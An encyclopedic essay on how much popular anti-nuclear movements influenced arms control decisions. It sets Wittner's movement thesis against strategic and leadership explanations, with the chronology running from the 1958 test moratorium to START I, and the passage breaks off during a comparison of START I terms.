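# How much popular anti-nuclear movements shaped arms control decisions

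## The protests, the treaties and what it means to shape a decision

Anti-nuclear movements are popular campaigns to stop governments from testing, building, deploying or using nuclear weapons. The earliest formed soon after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and at their largest, in the autumn of 1983, they brought several million people into the streets. Over the same decades the nuclear powers, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union, made a series of arms control agreements that limited the testing, number or types of their weapons without abolishing them. Historians, political scientists and former officials disagree about how much the campaigns influenced these agreements.

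### Three waves of protest

The usual chronology comes from the American historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement. In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), he counts three major upsurges since 1945, each larger than the one before.

Atomic scientists, advocates of world government and small pacifist groups drove the upsurge of the later 1940s, while survivors in Japan began to hold commemorations on Hiroshima Day. They lectured and lobbied more than they marched. The historian Benjamin Ziemann gives them less weight than Wittner does. In *A Quantum of Solace?* (2009), he describes the nuclear pacifists of those years as going against public opinion in much of Western Europe, and dates the first major wave from the early 1950s to 1963.

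The protests of 1954 to 1963 were mainly against nuclear testing. Hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, are far more powerful than the weapons of 1945. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the American "Bravo" test of 28 February 1954 had the force of 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. Its fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. In Japan 32 million people then signed a petition against the bomb, according to the editor's introduction to Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004), and activists formed Gensuikyo, the Japan Council Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs, to continue the campaign. American liberals founded SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, after a 1957 meeting at a Manhattan press club,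 according to the Museum of the City of New York's *Nuclear Disarmament* exhibition. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) followed in early 1958, with an Easter march between London and the weapons plant at Aldermaston that protesters in half a dozen other countries copied. Women Strike for Peace, an American network, and the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both blocs met, also date from these years.

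The Aldermaston marches drew as many as 150,000 people at their height, by Wittner's figures. A 1964 march from Marathon in Greece drew at least 250,000, but it shows why crowd size is an unreliable measure of opposition to nuclear weapons. Ziemann points out that the organizers also demanded the removal of American bases and self-determination for Cyprus, which in practice meant union with Greece. He sees the march as essentially an affirmation of Greek national identity.

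After about a decade of quiet, protest returned on a larger scale at the end of the 1970s. On 12 December 1979 NATO took its "double-track" decision to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles (low-flying, pilotless and jet-powered) in five West European countries unless negotiations led the Soviet Union to give up or reduce its SS-20s. The SS-20 was a mobile missile with a range of some 5,000 kilometres, so from Soviet soil it could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. The weapons on both sides became known as "Euromissiles". In April 1980 activists in several European capitals launched European Nuclear Disarmament, an appeal for a continent free of nuclear weapons from Poland to Portugal. The same month, four American organizations published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", written by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg. It became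 the charter of the Freeze campaign, which asked for a mutual, verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The other prominent groups were the Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, a revived CND, the new West German Green party and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which had American and Soviet co-founders.

The demonstrations of these years were far larger than the Aldermaston marches, though no one counted the crowds reliably. CND puts both the Bonn and the London demonstrations of October 1981 at about 250,000, and Ziemann gives 400,000 for Amsterdam that November. Wittner gives nearly a million for the New York rally of 12 June 1982, while *Disarmament Rally* (1982), published the following week in The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, reported estimates from 500,000 to a million. Estimates differ most for 22 October 1983. The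 archive clip *1 Million People Demonstrate against NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, in German History in Documents and Images, puts the turnout across West Germany at more than a million, including 200,000 in a human chain 108 kilometres long. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* reported 700,000 in four cities, and upwards of 200,000 in London. Hudson (2023), writing in praise of the CND march in *A remarkable triumph for popular protest*, gives 400,000 for London. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* estimated that a further 500,000 marched in The Hague that month. Wittner's total of five million for the whole autumn is an estimate built on figures of this kind, but even half that number would exceed anything in the earlier waves.

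### What the agreements limited

The 1958 test moratorium was not backed by a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests at the end of March, and on 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if Moscow and London did the same. All three governments rushed through a final round of tests before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The moratorium stopped every kind of test by the three powers but did not limit their stockpiles, their weapons production or the French bomb programme. It lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. Burr and Montford count more than 200 Soviet and American tests over those two years.

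On 5 August 1963 the same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders, according to the treaty text in DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*. Burr and Montford consider the treaty a public health success but also a failure, because the negotiators had wanted to ban all tests and the treaty instead made underground testing routine. France and China refused to sign.

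The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibited states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. It placed no limits on the arsenals of the five states that already had them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), beyond a promise to negotiate in good faith.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two further agreements in May 1972. "Strategic" weapons are those with which the superpowers could strike each other's homeland: intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and long-range bombers. The interim agreement, or SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers at 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with ceilings of 710 and 950 submarine tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It did not cover bombers, and it allowed both sides to put several independently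 aimed warheads on one missile (MIRVs), which the Americans had already begun to do. A missile force could therefore become several times more destructive under the freeze, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* dismisses the agreement as insignificant for arms control. The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against incoming missiles to two sites in each country, later one, but did not limit offensive missiles. It became an issue again in the 1980s because President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) of 1983, a programme for defence against ballistic missiles, threatened to breach it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

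The INF Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, went further than any of these. It abolished the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Euromissiles, but did not cover their strategic weapons or any weapons carried by ships, submarines or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The treaty allowed far more intrusive inspections than any before it. It lapsed in August 2019, after the United States withdrew.

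START I, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to cut strategic arsenals rather than just cap them. Each side had to cut down to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage.

### Where the dates meet

In *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's record of a discussion of his book, Wittner claims that the movement's peaks correlated with vigorous government action on arms control. When the two chronologies are set side by side, the claim holds for some rows but not others.

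| Years | Protest | Agreements and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | Scientists' and world-government groups; few large crowds | American plan for international control of atomic energy (1946), never agreed |
| 1954–57 | Japanese petition; Gensuikyo; SANE | None |
| 1958–60 | CND; Aldermaston marches | Test moratorium; Geneva talks |
| 1961–62 | Mass marches continue; Women Strike for Peace | Moratorium collapses; more than 200 tests |
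| 1963–64 | Marathon march (1964) | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) |
| 1965–75 | Steep decline | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); SALT I and ABM Treaty (1972) |
| 1979–80 | European Nuclear Disarmament; Freeze campaign | SALT II signed; NATO's double-track decision |
| 1981–82 | Bonn, London, Amsterdam, New York | Reagan's zero option (November 1981) |
| 1983 | The largest demonstrations in Europe | First American Euromissiles arrive |
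| 1985–87 | Ebbing, still substantial | Soviet test moratorium (1985–87); INF Treaty (1987) |
| 1991 | Sharp decline | START I |

The timing of protests and decisions matches most closely for nuclear testing. The moratorium and the 1963 treaty both came during the wave of protest against fallout, but so did the burst of test explosions in 1961 and 1962. Reagan proposed the zero option, an offer to cancel the American Euromissiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, five weeks after the big Bonn demonstration of 1981. The treaty that carried it out came four years after the protests peaked.

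The Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I and the ABM Treaty were all signed between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, when, according to Wittner, resistance to nuclear weapons declined dramatically. Yet in *The Power of Protest* he includes the SALT agreements among the measures of restraint that he credits to the movement. Some protest did continue in those years, and the political scientist David Meyer names antiballistic missiles as the target of one of the movement's campaigns, but nothing approached the Aldermaston marches in size. START I, which made the deepest cuts in strategic weapons, also came after the marches had thinned out. In 1983, when protest was at its strongest, NATO's new missiles still arrived in Europe on schedule.

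### Five outcomes

Dates alone cannot say what a movement changed, partly because "arms control policy" is several decisions that different people take at different times. Meyer credits the campaigns with constraining testing, some weapons systems and spending, and with helping arms control regimes to develop. Each of those is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Five outcomes cover most of what is in dispute:

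- Opening talks: in 1958 Eisenhower agreed to negotiate on a test ban, and the Geneva talks ran for more than three years without producing one.
- The content of an offer: the United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil to check a full test ban, and by 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.
- Signing: in August 1963 three governments put their names to a ban that left out underground tests, and with them the quarrel over inspections.
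- Ratification: President Carter signed SALT II, a successor to SALT I with equal ceilings for both sides, on 18 June 1979, and on 3 January 1980, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, asked the Senate to put off its debate; the treaty never took legal force.
- Which weapons a government builds or deploys: the Reagan administration wanted 200 MX missiles, a new intercontinental type with ten warheads each, and Congress paid for 50.

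A movement can win on one of these measures and lose on another in the same year. SALT II was never ratified, yet the Reagan administration, which had denounced it, kept to its limits for years. The Freeze campaign's resolution passed the House in 1983 but failed in the Senate, and Wittner concedes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that no American government ever negotiated the freeze the campaign asked for. Judged by signed agreements, the campaign achieved nothing, but whether it affected the MX vote or the tone of Reagan's offers to Moscow is a separate question.

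More than a million people protested in West Germany in the autumn of 1983, but the Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved the missiles anyway, and the first of them reached Mutlangen, near Stuttgart, within days. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues write in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* that the government thought the affair had strengthened it, yet later in the decade considered another public debate, over modernizing NATO's short-range missiles, infeasible. If they are right, the protests made it harder for the government to pursue that modernization, even though they had not stopped the 1983 deployment.

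### Three explanations

This section considers three competing explanations of why governments accepted restraint. The movement thesis, which Wittner has argued most fully, is that popular protest was a main cause. The strategic explanation is that states accept arms control when the military balance, technology or cost makes it serve their interests. The leadership explanation is that the outcome resulted from the convictions and choices of particular people, above all Reagan and Gorbachev.

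Few specialists hold any of the three views without qualification. At the Wilson Center discussion, David Patterson, a former editor of the American government's official diplomatic documents, broadly accepted Wittner's thesis but thought the movement was only one of several important factors. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, agreed that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement daily. But Wittner's description of beleaguered officials did not match his experience, in which the government worked at least as hard as the protesters to influence public opinion.

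## The case that protest moved governments

In his trilogy *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, published between 1995 and 2003, Lawrence Wittner argues that states in a world of rivals look to arms for their safety. A state that develops a weapon therefore tends to use it, he writes, and seldom gives it up before it has something more powerful. When a nuclear power neither uses the bomb nor builds all it could, Wittner looks for a cause outside government, and he finds it in the popular movement. He compares a history of nuclear restraint without that movement to a history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement.

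Wittner uses US presidents to show what governments wanted at the outset. Truman called the Hiroshima bomb "the greatest thing in history". Eisenhower thought nuclear weapons should "be used exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Kennedy campaigned on a missile build-up, Carter championed the MX, and Reagan had opposed every arms control treaty his predecessors signed. George H. W. Bush broke off negotiations soon after taking office. All of them later accepted some limits, and Wittner argues that this was because the public had made the weapons politically harder to test, deploy and use. Eisenhower complained that tests were "not evil", but that people had come to believe they were. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, wrote that NATO could not risk another crisis over deploying nuclear weapons, and the administration gave up its plan to modernize short-range missiles in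 Europe. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser during the Vietnam War, recalled that no president could have expected the country's support if he had used the bomb there.

The claim that protest helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons is the most ambitious and the hardest to establish. *An Intellectual Activist*, a sympathetic review of Wittner's memoir in New Politics, repeats his argument that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use them in Korea and Vietnam, where it faced no such threat. That argument assumes that the Soviet Union, a nuclear power since 1949 and an ally of America's enemies in both wars, would have stayed out.

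### What officials admitted

Wittner (2015), in *Kyle Harvey. American Anti-Nuclear Activism, 1975–1990*, explains that serious studies of the protests had to wait until the movement's records became available and researchers could interview the people involved. He drew on those records, on government papers from the United States, Western Europe and the former communist states, and on interviews with officials.

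Wittner trusts what officials said in private, or after leaving office, over what they said in public at the time. Officials who had fought the anti-nuclear movement had little reason to exaggerate its strength. In 1992 Bush told voters, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." In an essay for Boston Review, Wittner contrasts this with what members of the Reagan administration told him. Thomas Graham, a senior arms control official, said the administration had seen the Freeze campaign as "a real threat". Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, described a White House group he chaired from the spring of 1982, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies. He told them to leave their desks and make at least four public appearances each within thirty days.

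The McFarlane interview is good evidence that the White House was worried. But he described a publicity campaign against the Freeze, and a government can work hard to sway public opinion without changing its policy. Wittner has better evidence, because in it an official links the pressure to a decision. As a student in 1961, Wittner picketed the White House against new nuclear tests and thought it rather pointless. Years later he found an oral history by Adrian Fisher, who had been deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Fisher said that public pressure, including the pickets, had made Kennedy put off testing until the following April. Fisher must have meant atmospheric tests, since underground tests had begun again within weeks.

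David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that interviews and memoirs yield little evidence either way, because leaders dislike giving protesters credit, especially on national security. He prefers to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest. But if officials are reluctant to credit protesters, an admission that protest mattered should count for more than a denial. A greater difficulty is that some officials wanted arms control anyway and found public pressure a useful argument for it. After the 1984 election George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned Reagan that Congress would not pay for key weapons without meaningful negotiations. Shultz favoured negotiating, so his warning may reflect the pressure he felt or merely the argument he expected to work.

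### How pressure reached the White House

Wittner describes one direct way that protest influenced governments, through votes and money, and several indirect ways. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, told the president that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for him in 1984. McFarlane said that weapons needed appropriations, which needed political support, so "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name".

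Protest also influenced the administration indirectly, through people who had leverage over it. Senators demanded a serious commitment to arms reduction in return for their votes for even a smaller MX force. In Europe, according to the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, allied ministers pressed harder for a missile agreement as the demonstrations multiplied. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, remembered their governments as "scared to death" of their publics. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev often met activists and, by Wittner's account, took their advice in 1987 when he stopped making an agreement on the Euromissiles conditional on limits to SDI.

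Wittner adds that an offer made for show can bind the government that makes it. Reagan had told Europeans for years that he wanted no intermediate-range missiles on either side. When Gorbachev agreed, Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite". On this view, protest could produce a treaty years after the demonstrations had ended, even if some of the offer's drafters had hoped Moscow would refuse it.

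The indirect routes make Wittner's thesis more plausible, since few people think a march alone changes a president's mind, but they also make it harder to prove. A senator, a Dutch minister and a Soviet general secretary each had their own reasons to want an agreement, and Wittner has to show that protest also influenced their decisions.

### More limited versions

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a more modest claim than Wittner and is more specific about where protest mattered. *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) examines Eisenhower's first arms control initiatives, his turn to a test ban, the decision to begin SALT and Reagan's response to the Freeze. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) sums up this work and concludes that protest mattered at the beginning and the end of the process but hardly at all in between.

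Before talks begin, protest can force a government to "do something". Reagan's officials meant to put off talks until they had modernized the American arsenal, but the Freeze campaign made them negotiate with the Soviets earlier than they had planned. Protest can also move one proposal ahead of others. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace", and Knopf credits protest at home and abroad with making a halt to testing the priority. Outsiders had little influence over the terms once negotiators were at work, but campaigners could help a sympathetic president get an agreement through the Senate.

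Knopf also separates the ways in which activists can exert influence:

- They can mobilize public opinion and press on the government from outside.
- They can form coalitions with members of Congress.
- They can strengthen officials who already agree with them in arguments inside the government.
- They can deal directly with people in the other superpower. Knopf calls Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* the definitive account of this work.

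Information and moral argument can persuade officials when pressure does not. Forsberg's research institute tried to supply analysis for officials and proposals that could rally the public. In the third of these pathways, the Shultz warning counts as influence even if Shultz wanted talks all along, because the movement gave him something he could use to win the argument.

Knopf (1998) also tested the claim statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*. He analyzed several variables, supported the analysis with case studies, and identified protest as a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. The analysis can separate protest only from the other influences he measured, and it covers only one of the five outcomes, the willingness to enter talks. Wittner and Knopf disagree about content. Wittner believes that public pressure shaped the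 American position on the Euromissiles, including Reagan's decision in March 1983 to set the zero option aside for a compromise, while Knopf thinks the terms of superpower agreements followed a logic of their own.

Meyer makes a more modest claim still, that the movements worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while". In his account, they grow when experts disagree over policy and the losing side turns to the public for help. As protest spreads, the government responds by restoring something like the policy it had abandoned. Protest in the early 1980s, for example, brought back an arms control process that Reagan's officials had wanted to suspend. Meyer also sees a drawback in such victories, because a treaty reassures people while the arms race can continue. The number of nuclear tests rose after the 1963 ban, though they were now underground. The ABM Treaty, which followed a campaign against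 missile defences, also made the offensive arms race cheaper to continue. In *Froze and reversed the arms race*, a June 2026 post on his blog Politics Outdoors, Meyer credits the Freeze with a part in the Democratic gains of 1982 and in Reagan's change of tone, but says that Gorbachev made the agreements possible.

David Cortright, who helped lead the American movement in the 1980s and later became a scholar of peace movements, is more confident. In 1987 the West German Greens invited him to a conference on the INF Treaty, and he found them glum because they had failed to stop the missiles in 1983. He told them to claim the treaty as their own. Cortright (2024) writes in *Peace Movements and Policy* that "movements may win even as they appear to lose." The Euromissiles are a fair example, but if every defeat may turn out to be a victory, no outcome can count against the thesis. Cortright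 therefore has to show how a defeat led to the later success.

Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* (2023), as described in Colbourn (2024), in *Ideas, Influence, and Impact*, treats nuclear abolitionism in the 1980s as a diverse movement that included Reagan and Gorbachev as well as grassroots campaigners. Freeman argues that abolitionists played a significant part in ending the Cold War, though she acknowledges that causation is complicated and that abolitionism had its limits. Her approach suits a period in which a president and a general secretary both said they wanted a world without nuclear weapons. But it makes it harder to judge how much credit protest deserves, because if Reagan was himself an abolitionist, the success of abolitionists does not prove that protest moved him.

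### Objections and replies

At the launch of Wittner's third volume, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition*, Ambassador James Goodby agreed that public pressure had affected policy but objected that Wittner neglected career diplomats and treated presidents as if they took office without opinions. He said Reagan was the most anti-nuclear president and rejected the treaties he inherited because they did not go far enough. Wittner accepts that Reagan had qualms about nuclear weapons but thinks his fierce anti-communism outweighed them until the public intervened. Wittner can also point out that Reagan called SALT II "appeasement" in the 1980 campaign, which suggests he did not object only because the cuts were too small. Neither point settles how much of the later change came from Reagan himself.

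The reviewer in New Politics admires Wittner's trilogy but thinks it overstates some successes, citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. Officials did take public opinion into account, but Kennedy offered to remove American missiles from Turkey only if Moscow kept the bargain secret, so Khrushchev had to accept public humiliation or risk war. The reviewer considers this reckless rather than restrained. He adds that Wittner never claims activists alone decided events.

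The historian Jon Peterson argues in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) that Wittner credits the Freeze with ending the arms race without acknowledging that it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. He uses White House files from 1982 to show that aides treated the campaign as a domestic political problem. They hoped to divide its religious supporters over abortion, which insiders called a "public relations goldmine". Reagan did not mention the huge New York march in his diary for 12 June 1982. But Peterson thinks Reagan launched SDI partly in response to the Freeze, whose supporters then opposed the programme.

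Cortright disputes the historian Henry Maar's claim that Reagan's re-election in 1984 did the campaign "irreparable damage". He points to later cuts in funding for the MX and SDI, and to the votes in Congress that stopped American nuclear tests. The testing law dates from 1992, ten years after the New York march. The indirect routes Wittner describes, through Congress, the allies and Gorbachev, also remained open after 1984. Peterson's files are strong on 1982 but contain little on the second term, so he shows how the White House fought the campaign better than he shows that the campaign later failed. Still, a funding cut is not a treaty, and it was Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 that transformed the negotiations.

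Peterson also observes that former members dominate the writing about the Freeze. Wittner, for example, has served on the board of Peace Action, an American disarmament group, and Knopf organized students for the Freeze and then worked as an intern against the MX. Yet Knopf concluded that protest had little influence over the terms of treaties, a finding a campaigner would be unlikely to want. Peterson himself calls the third volume of Wittner's trilogy, which covers the Freeze, comprehensive and fair to the various sides. Participants are likely to notice evidence of influence that others miss, and perhaps to stop looking once they have found it, while former officials are tempted to discount such evidence.

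The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence research institute, raises the different problem that disarmament campaigns put far more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. Voters could not remove Gorbachev, so Wittner has to explain Soviet decisions another way, by showing either that campaigners persuaded Gorbachev or that he hoped to win over Western opinion. Evidence about Congress or the Bundestag cannot support either explanation.

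### What should follow if Wittner is right

If protest was a main cause of restraint, restraint should weaken when protest does. Wittner made this argument in 2004, writing that after the Cold War public pressure waned, India and Pakistan became nuclear powers, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The strategic and leadership explanations give no reason to expect this pattern. But the Soviet collapse changed the military balance and the public mood together, so it may explain both the decline in protest and the weakening of restraint. Warhead numbers do not fit the pattern. Meyer notes that the big powers' arsenals shrank substantially in the decades after the Berlin Wall fell, when few people were marching.

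Governments in the same strategic position should also behave differently if voters can hurt some of them more than others. The Dutch and West German governments belonged to the same alliance and faced the same SS-20s. The Dutch government did not think it could get the missiles through parliament, and put off the decision until 1985. The West German government faced enormous protests but had a majority in the Bundestag, and it took its missiles on time. Neither the military balance nor the size of the protests alone can explain the difference.

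Finally, if protest moved governments, there should be evidence, preferably in papers written before the decision, that officials gave way against their own wishes and cited the public as the reason. Shultz's request for talks is weak evidence because he already favoured them. Weinberger is a better case. He wanted the missiles in Europe and resisted the zero option because he feared that the Soviets would accept it, then went along with it. By Reagan's account, though, Weinberger was persuaded by the argument that the offer would put Moscow on the defensive in the contest for European opinion.

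## The case that strategy, technology and cost decided

Weinberger came to support the zero option because he thought it would put Moscow on the defensive. Supporters of the strategic explanation think governments usually approach arms control this way. They argue that a state with an armed rival wants safety and, if possible, an advantage, and signs a treaty that offers some of either. On this view, protesters may change how a president describes the treaty, but he would have signed it without them.

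On this view, governments give up weapons they no longer need or could never make work. They try to limit a rival where it is ahead or catching up, and keep their own strengths out of the agreement. They sign only what they can verify, since a rival that cheats in secret may gain more than the treaty was worth. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) supports the point about verification. It compares three American attempts at nuclear cooperation with Moscow in the 1950s and 1960s and finds that agreements were more likely to last when cheating was hard to conceal. It also finds that cooperation was more likely when neither government thought the other would gain more from it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments bargain for advantage. SALT I and the ABM Treaty suggest that both can be true, because in 1972 each side could believe it had done well.

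### Parity, satellites and the cost of defence

During the Cuban missile crisis the United States had far more strategic weapons than the Soviet Union. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union was building silos quickly and the United States had stopped adding to its own. President Nixon wrote to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that the Soviets had "closed the gap" (quoted in Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). Rough parity made a bargain possible, because a government that is far ahead has little reason to stop building and one that is far behind will not agree to stay there. Once each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, extra launchers added little to either side's safety. The SALT I ceilings left the Soviet Union with more launchers, but they halted a build-up that Congress was unlikely to pay to match.

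Both governments also had reasons to doubt missile defence. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) reports that a Soviet scientific committee had concluded by October 1967 that a national missile defence was technically impossible. After the first round of SALT in November 1969, the Soviet leadership decided that it had no prospect of building a large system that worked, so it made sense to restrain the Americans, who were better at electronics and might succeed. In Washington, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had wanted an agreement since the mid-1960s. They were already paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and McNamara reasoned that Moscow could add warheads more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. Later events support his reasoning. The Army declared the one American site, in North Dakota, fully operational in September 1975,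 and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

Disputes over inspection had repeatedly stalled earlier negotiations. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, and Moscow rejected the idea within two weeks. By the late 1960s American satellites were photographing Soviet territory without permission, and analysts could count silos and submarines from the pictures. The 1972 SALT I agreements therefore needed no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other instruments, which the texts call "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Because the photographs could not show how many warheads each missile carried, SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, and the number of warheads grew.

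Verification limited what the superpowers could sign, but the limit depended on what they wanted. Governments could choose weapons that were hard to count. James Schlesinger, Nixon's third defence secretary, told his British counterpart that "an attractive aspect of cruise missiles is that they increase the problems of verification". When the INF Treaty and START I later allowed inspectors onto missile bases, the main change was that Moscow had agreed to let them in.

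### SALT as a way to compete

Several historians and political scientists working from declassified papers now see SALT as a form of competition between the superpowers, whereas the older view is that they cooperated to make war less likely. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, argues that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer the nuclear contest toward areas where the United States had the advantage. His earlier article, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), finds that some Nixon administration officials supported the same limits in the ABM Treaty for opposite reasons.

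William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, wanted to ban missile defences because they thought a country that could absorb a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American defences would outclass anything the Soviets could build. They proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen major sites. In August 1969 the Senate divided 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president's vote saved the funding. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future, so they began to promote a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorized. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and Moscow immediately accepted them in principle.

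Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they defended missile fields, and in 1971 the Pentagon began demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet delegation held out for equal numbers and got them. But the Pentagon kept the right to run a site, test components and research new kinds of defence. It also won a clause letting either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, despite objections from Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates. These terms let Laird regard the treaty as a pause until the technology and Congress were ready, even though Smith could regard it as permanent.

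Brendan Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) extends this reading to all of the 1970s. American presidents had superior technology but struggled to get Congress to pay for large numbers of weapons, while Soviet leaders were better at producing missiles in quantity. Green argues that the United States therefore used arms control to cap numbers and left itself free to improve accuracy and guidance.

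*H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) is favorable to Green's book but includes two objections. Charles Glaser thinks Green underestimates the armed services' influence on arms control policy, so what looks like national strategy may partly be the preference of one institution. Fiona Cunningham finds nothing in the documents about how American leaders expected a better arsenal to help them in a crisis if it still could not prevent devastating retaliation. If she is right, they pursued an advantage without having worked out how to use it, and interest explains less of their policy than it seems to.

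### Missile sites in the suburbs

Congress's reluctance to pay for missile defence is central to these accounts, and protest contributed to it. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced the Sentinel system, and the Army picked sites for its nuclear-armed interceptors near the cities they would defend, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Over the winter of 1968–69 residents filled public meetings to object, and scientists, including some from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, told them the system was dangerous and would not work. Laird suspended construction in February 1969. In March Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which moved most of the sites away from cities to protect missile silos.

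The protests thus directly affected where the government would build, but their effect on the treaty was less direct. Maurer's documents show that the Senate fight changed Laird's mind, but the senators had several reasons to oppose Safeguard. Cameron traces the revolt mainly to Vietnam. Opposition to the war was becoming opposition to the whole military side of containment, and Safeguard, which critics attacked as expensive and unworkable, was an early target. On his account, the large protest movement Nixon faced in 1969 was against the Vietnam War.

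There would probably have been an ABM Treaty without the Safeguard fight. Johnson and McNamara wanted one before the Army had chosen any suburban sites, and the Soviet leadership had its own reasons by the end of 1969. The treaty's low ceiling would have been less likely. The Pentagon had insisted that any agreement allow all twelve sites, and it dropped the demand because of Congress. Knopf found that outsiders rarely influence the terms of a treaty once negotiators are at work. The Safeguard fight took place before the administration had settled its position, which may be why it influenced the terms.

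### Agreements without crowds

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example for the strategic explanation, since the superpowers shared an interest in it that owed little to protest. Cameron describes both the treaty and the 1963 test ban as ways to contain threats to their dominance. China tested a bomb in October 1964, although the CIA thought the country was close to bare subsistence, and McNamara thought as many as seven states besides West Germany could soon have one. New nuclear powers would be harder for Washington or Moscow to influence, and might drag the superpowers into a war.

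The main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was West Germany. The United States had been planning a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give the Germans a part in nuclear operations. Moscow saw this as a step towards a German bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 Washington and Moscow worked out a compromise. Washington quietly dropped the fleet and gave Bonn a permanent seat on a NATO committee for nuclear planning. Moscow stopped asking for a text that would forbid existing arrangements under which allied forces trained to deliver American weapons. McDonnell calls this the critical agreement that made the treaty possible. Diplomats reached it by accepting wording that neither expressly permitted nor prohibited the arrangements, at a time when few people were marching against the bomb. The superpowers gave up little in the treaty, since their promise to negotiate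 on disarmament set no dates or numbers.

START I is more surprising, because both superpowers agreed to deep cuts in their own strategic forces after protest had faded. *Negotiating Primacy*, published in the Texas National Security Review, argues that American negotiators used the treaty to shift the nuclear balance in their favour. They described their aim as "strategic stability", which in 1960s arms control theory meant that neither side could gain by striking first, because both could always retaliate. The Reagan administration kept the phrase but applied it mainly to the large Soviet missiles in silos, and played down the growing accuracy of its own weapons at sea and on bombers.

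Cameron compares the positions of 1985 with the final text on five issues. The United States got its way on three of them, got most of what it wanted on a fourth, and gave way on one:

- Heavy missiles: Moscow had resisted special cuts to its SS-18s but agreed to halve them, from 308 to 154.
- Missile defence: Moscow had wanted limits on SDI as the price of any cuts, and received none.
- Bombers: a B-52 could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles and counted as 10 warheads. A bomber without such missiles counted as one, whatever its load.
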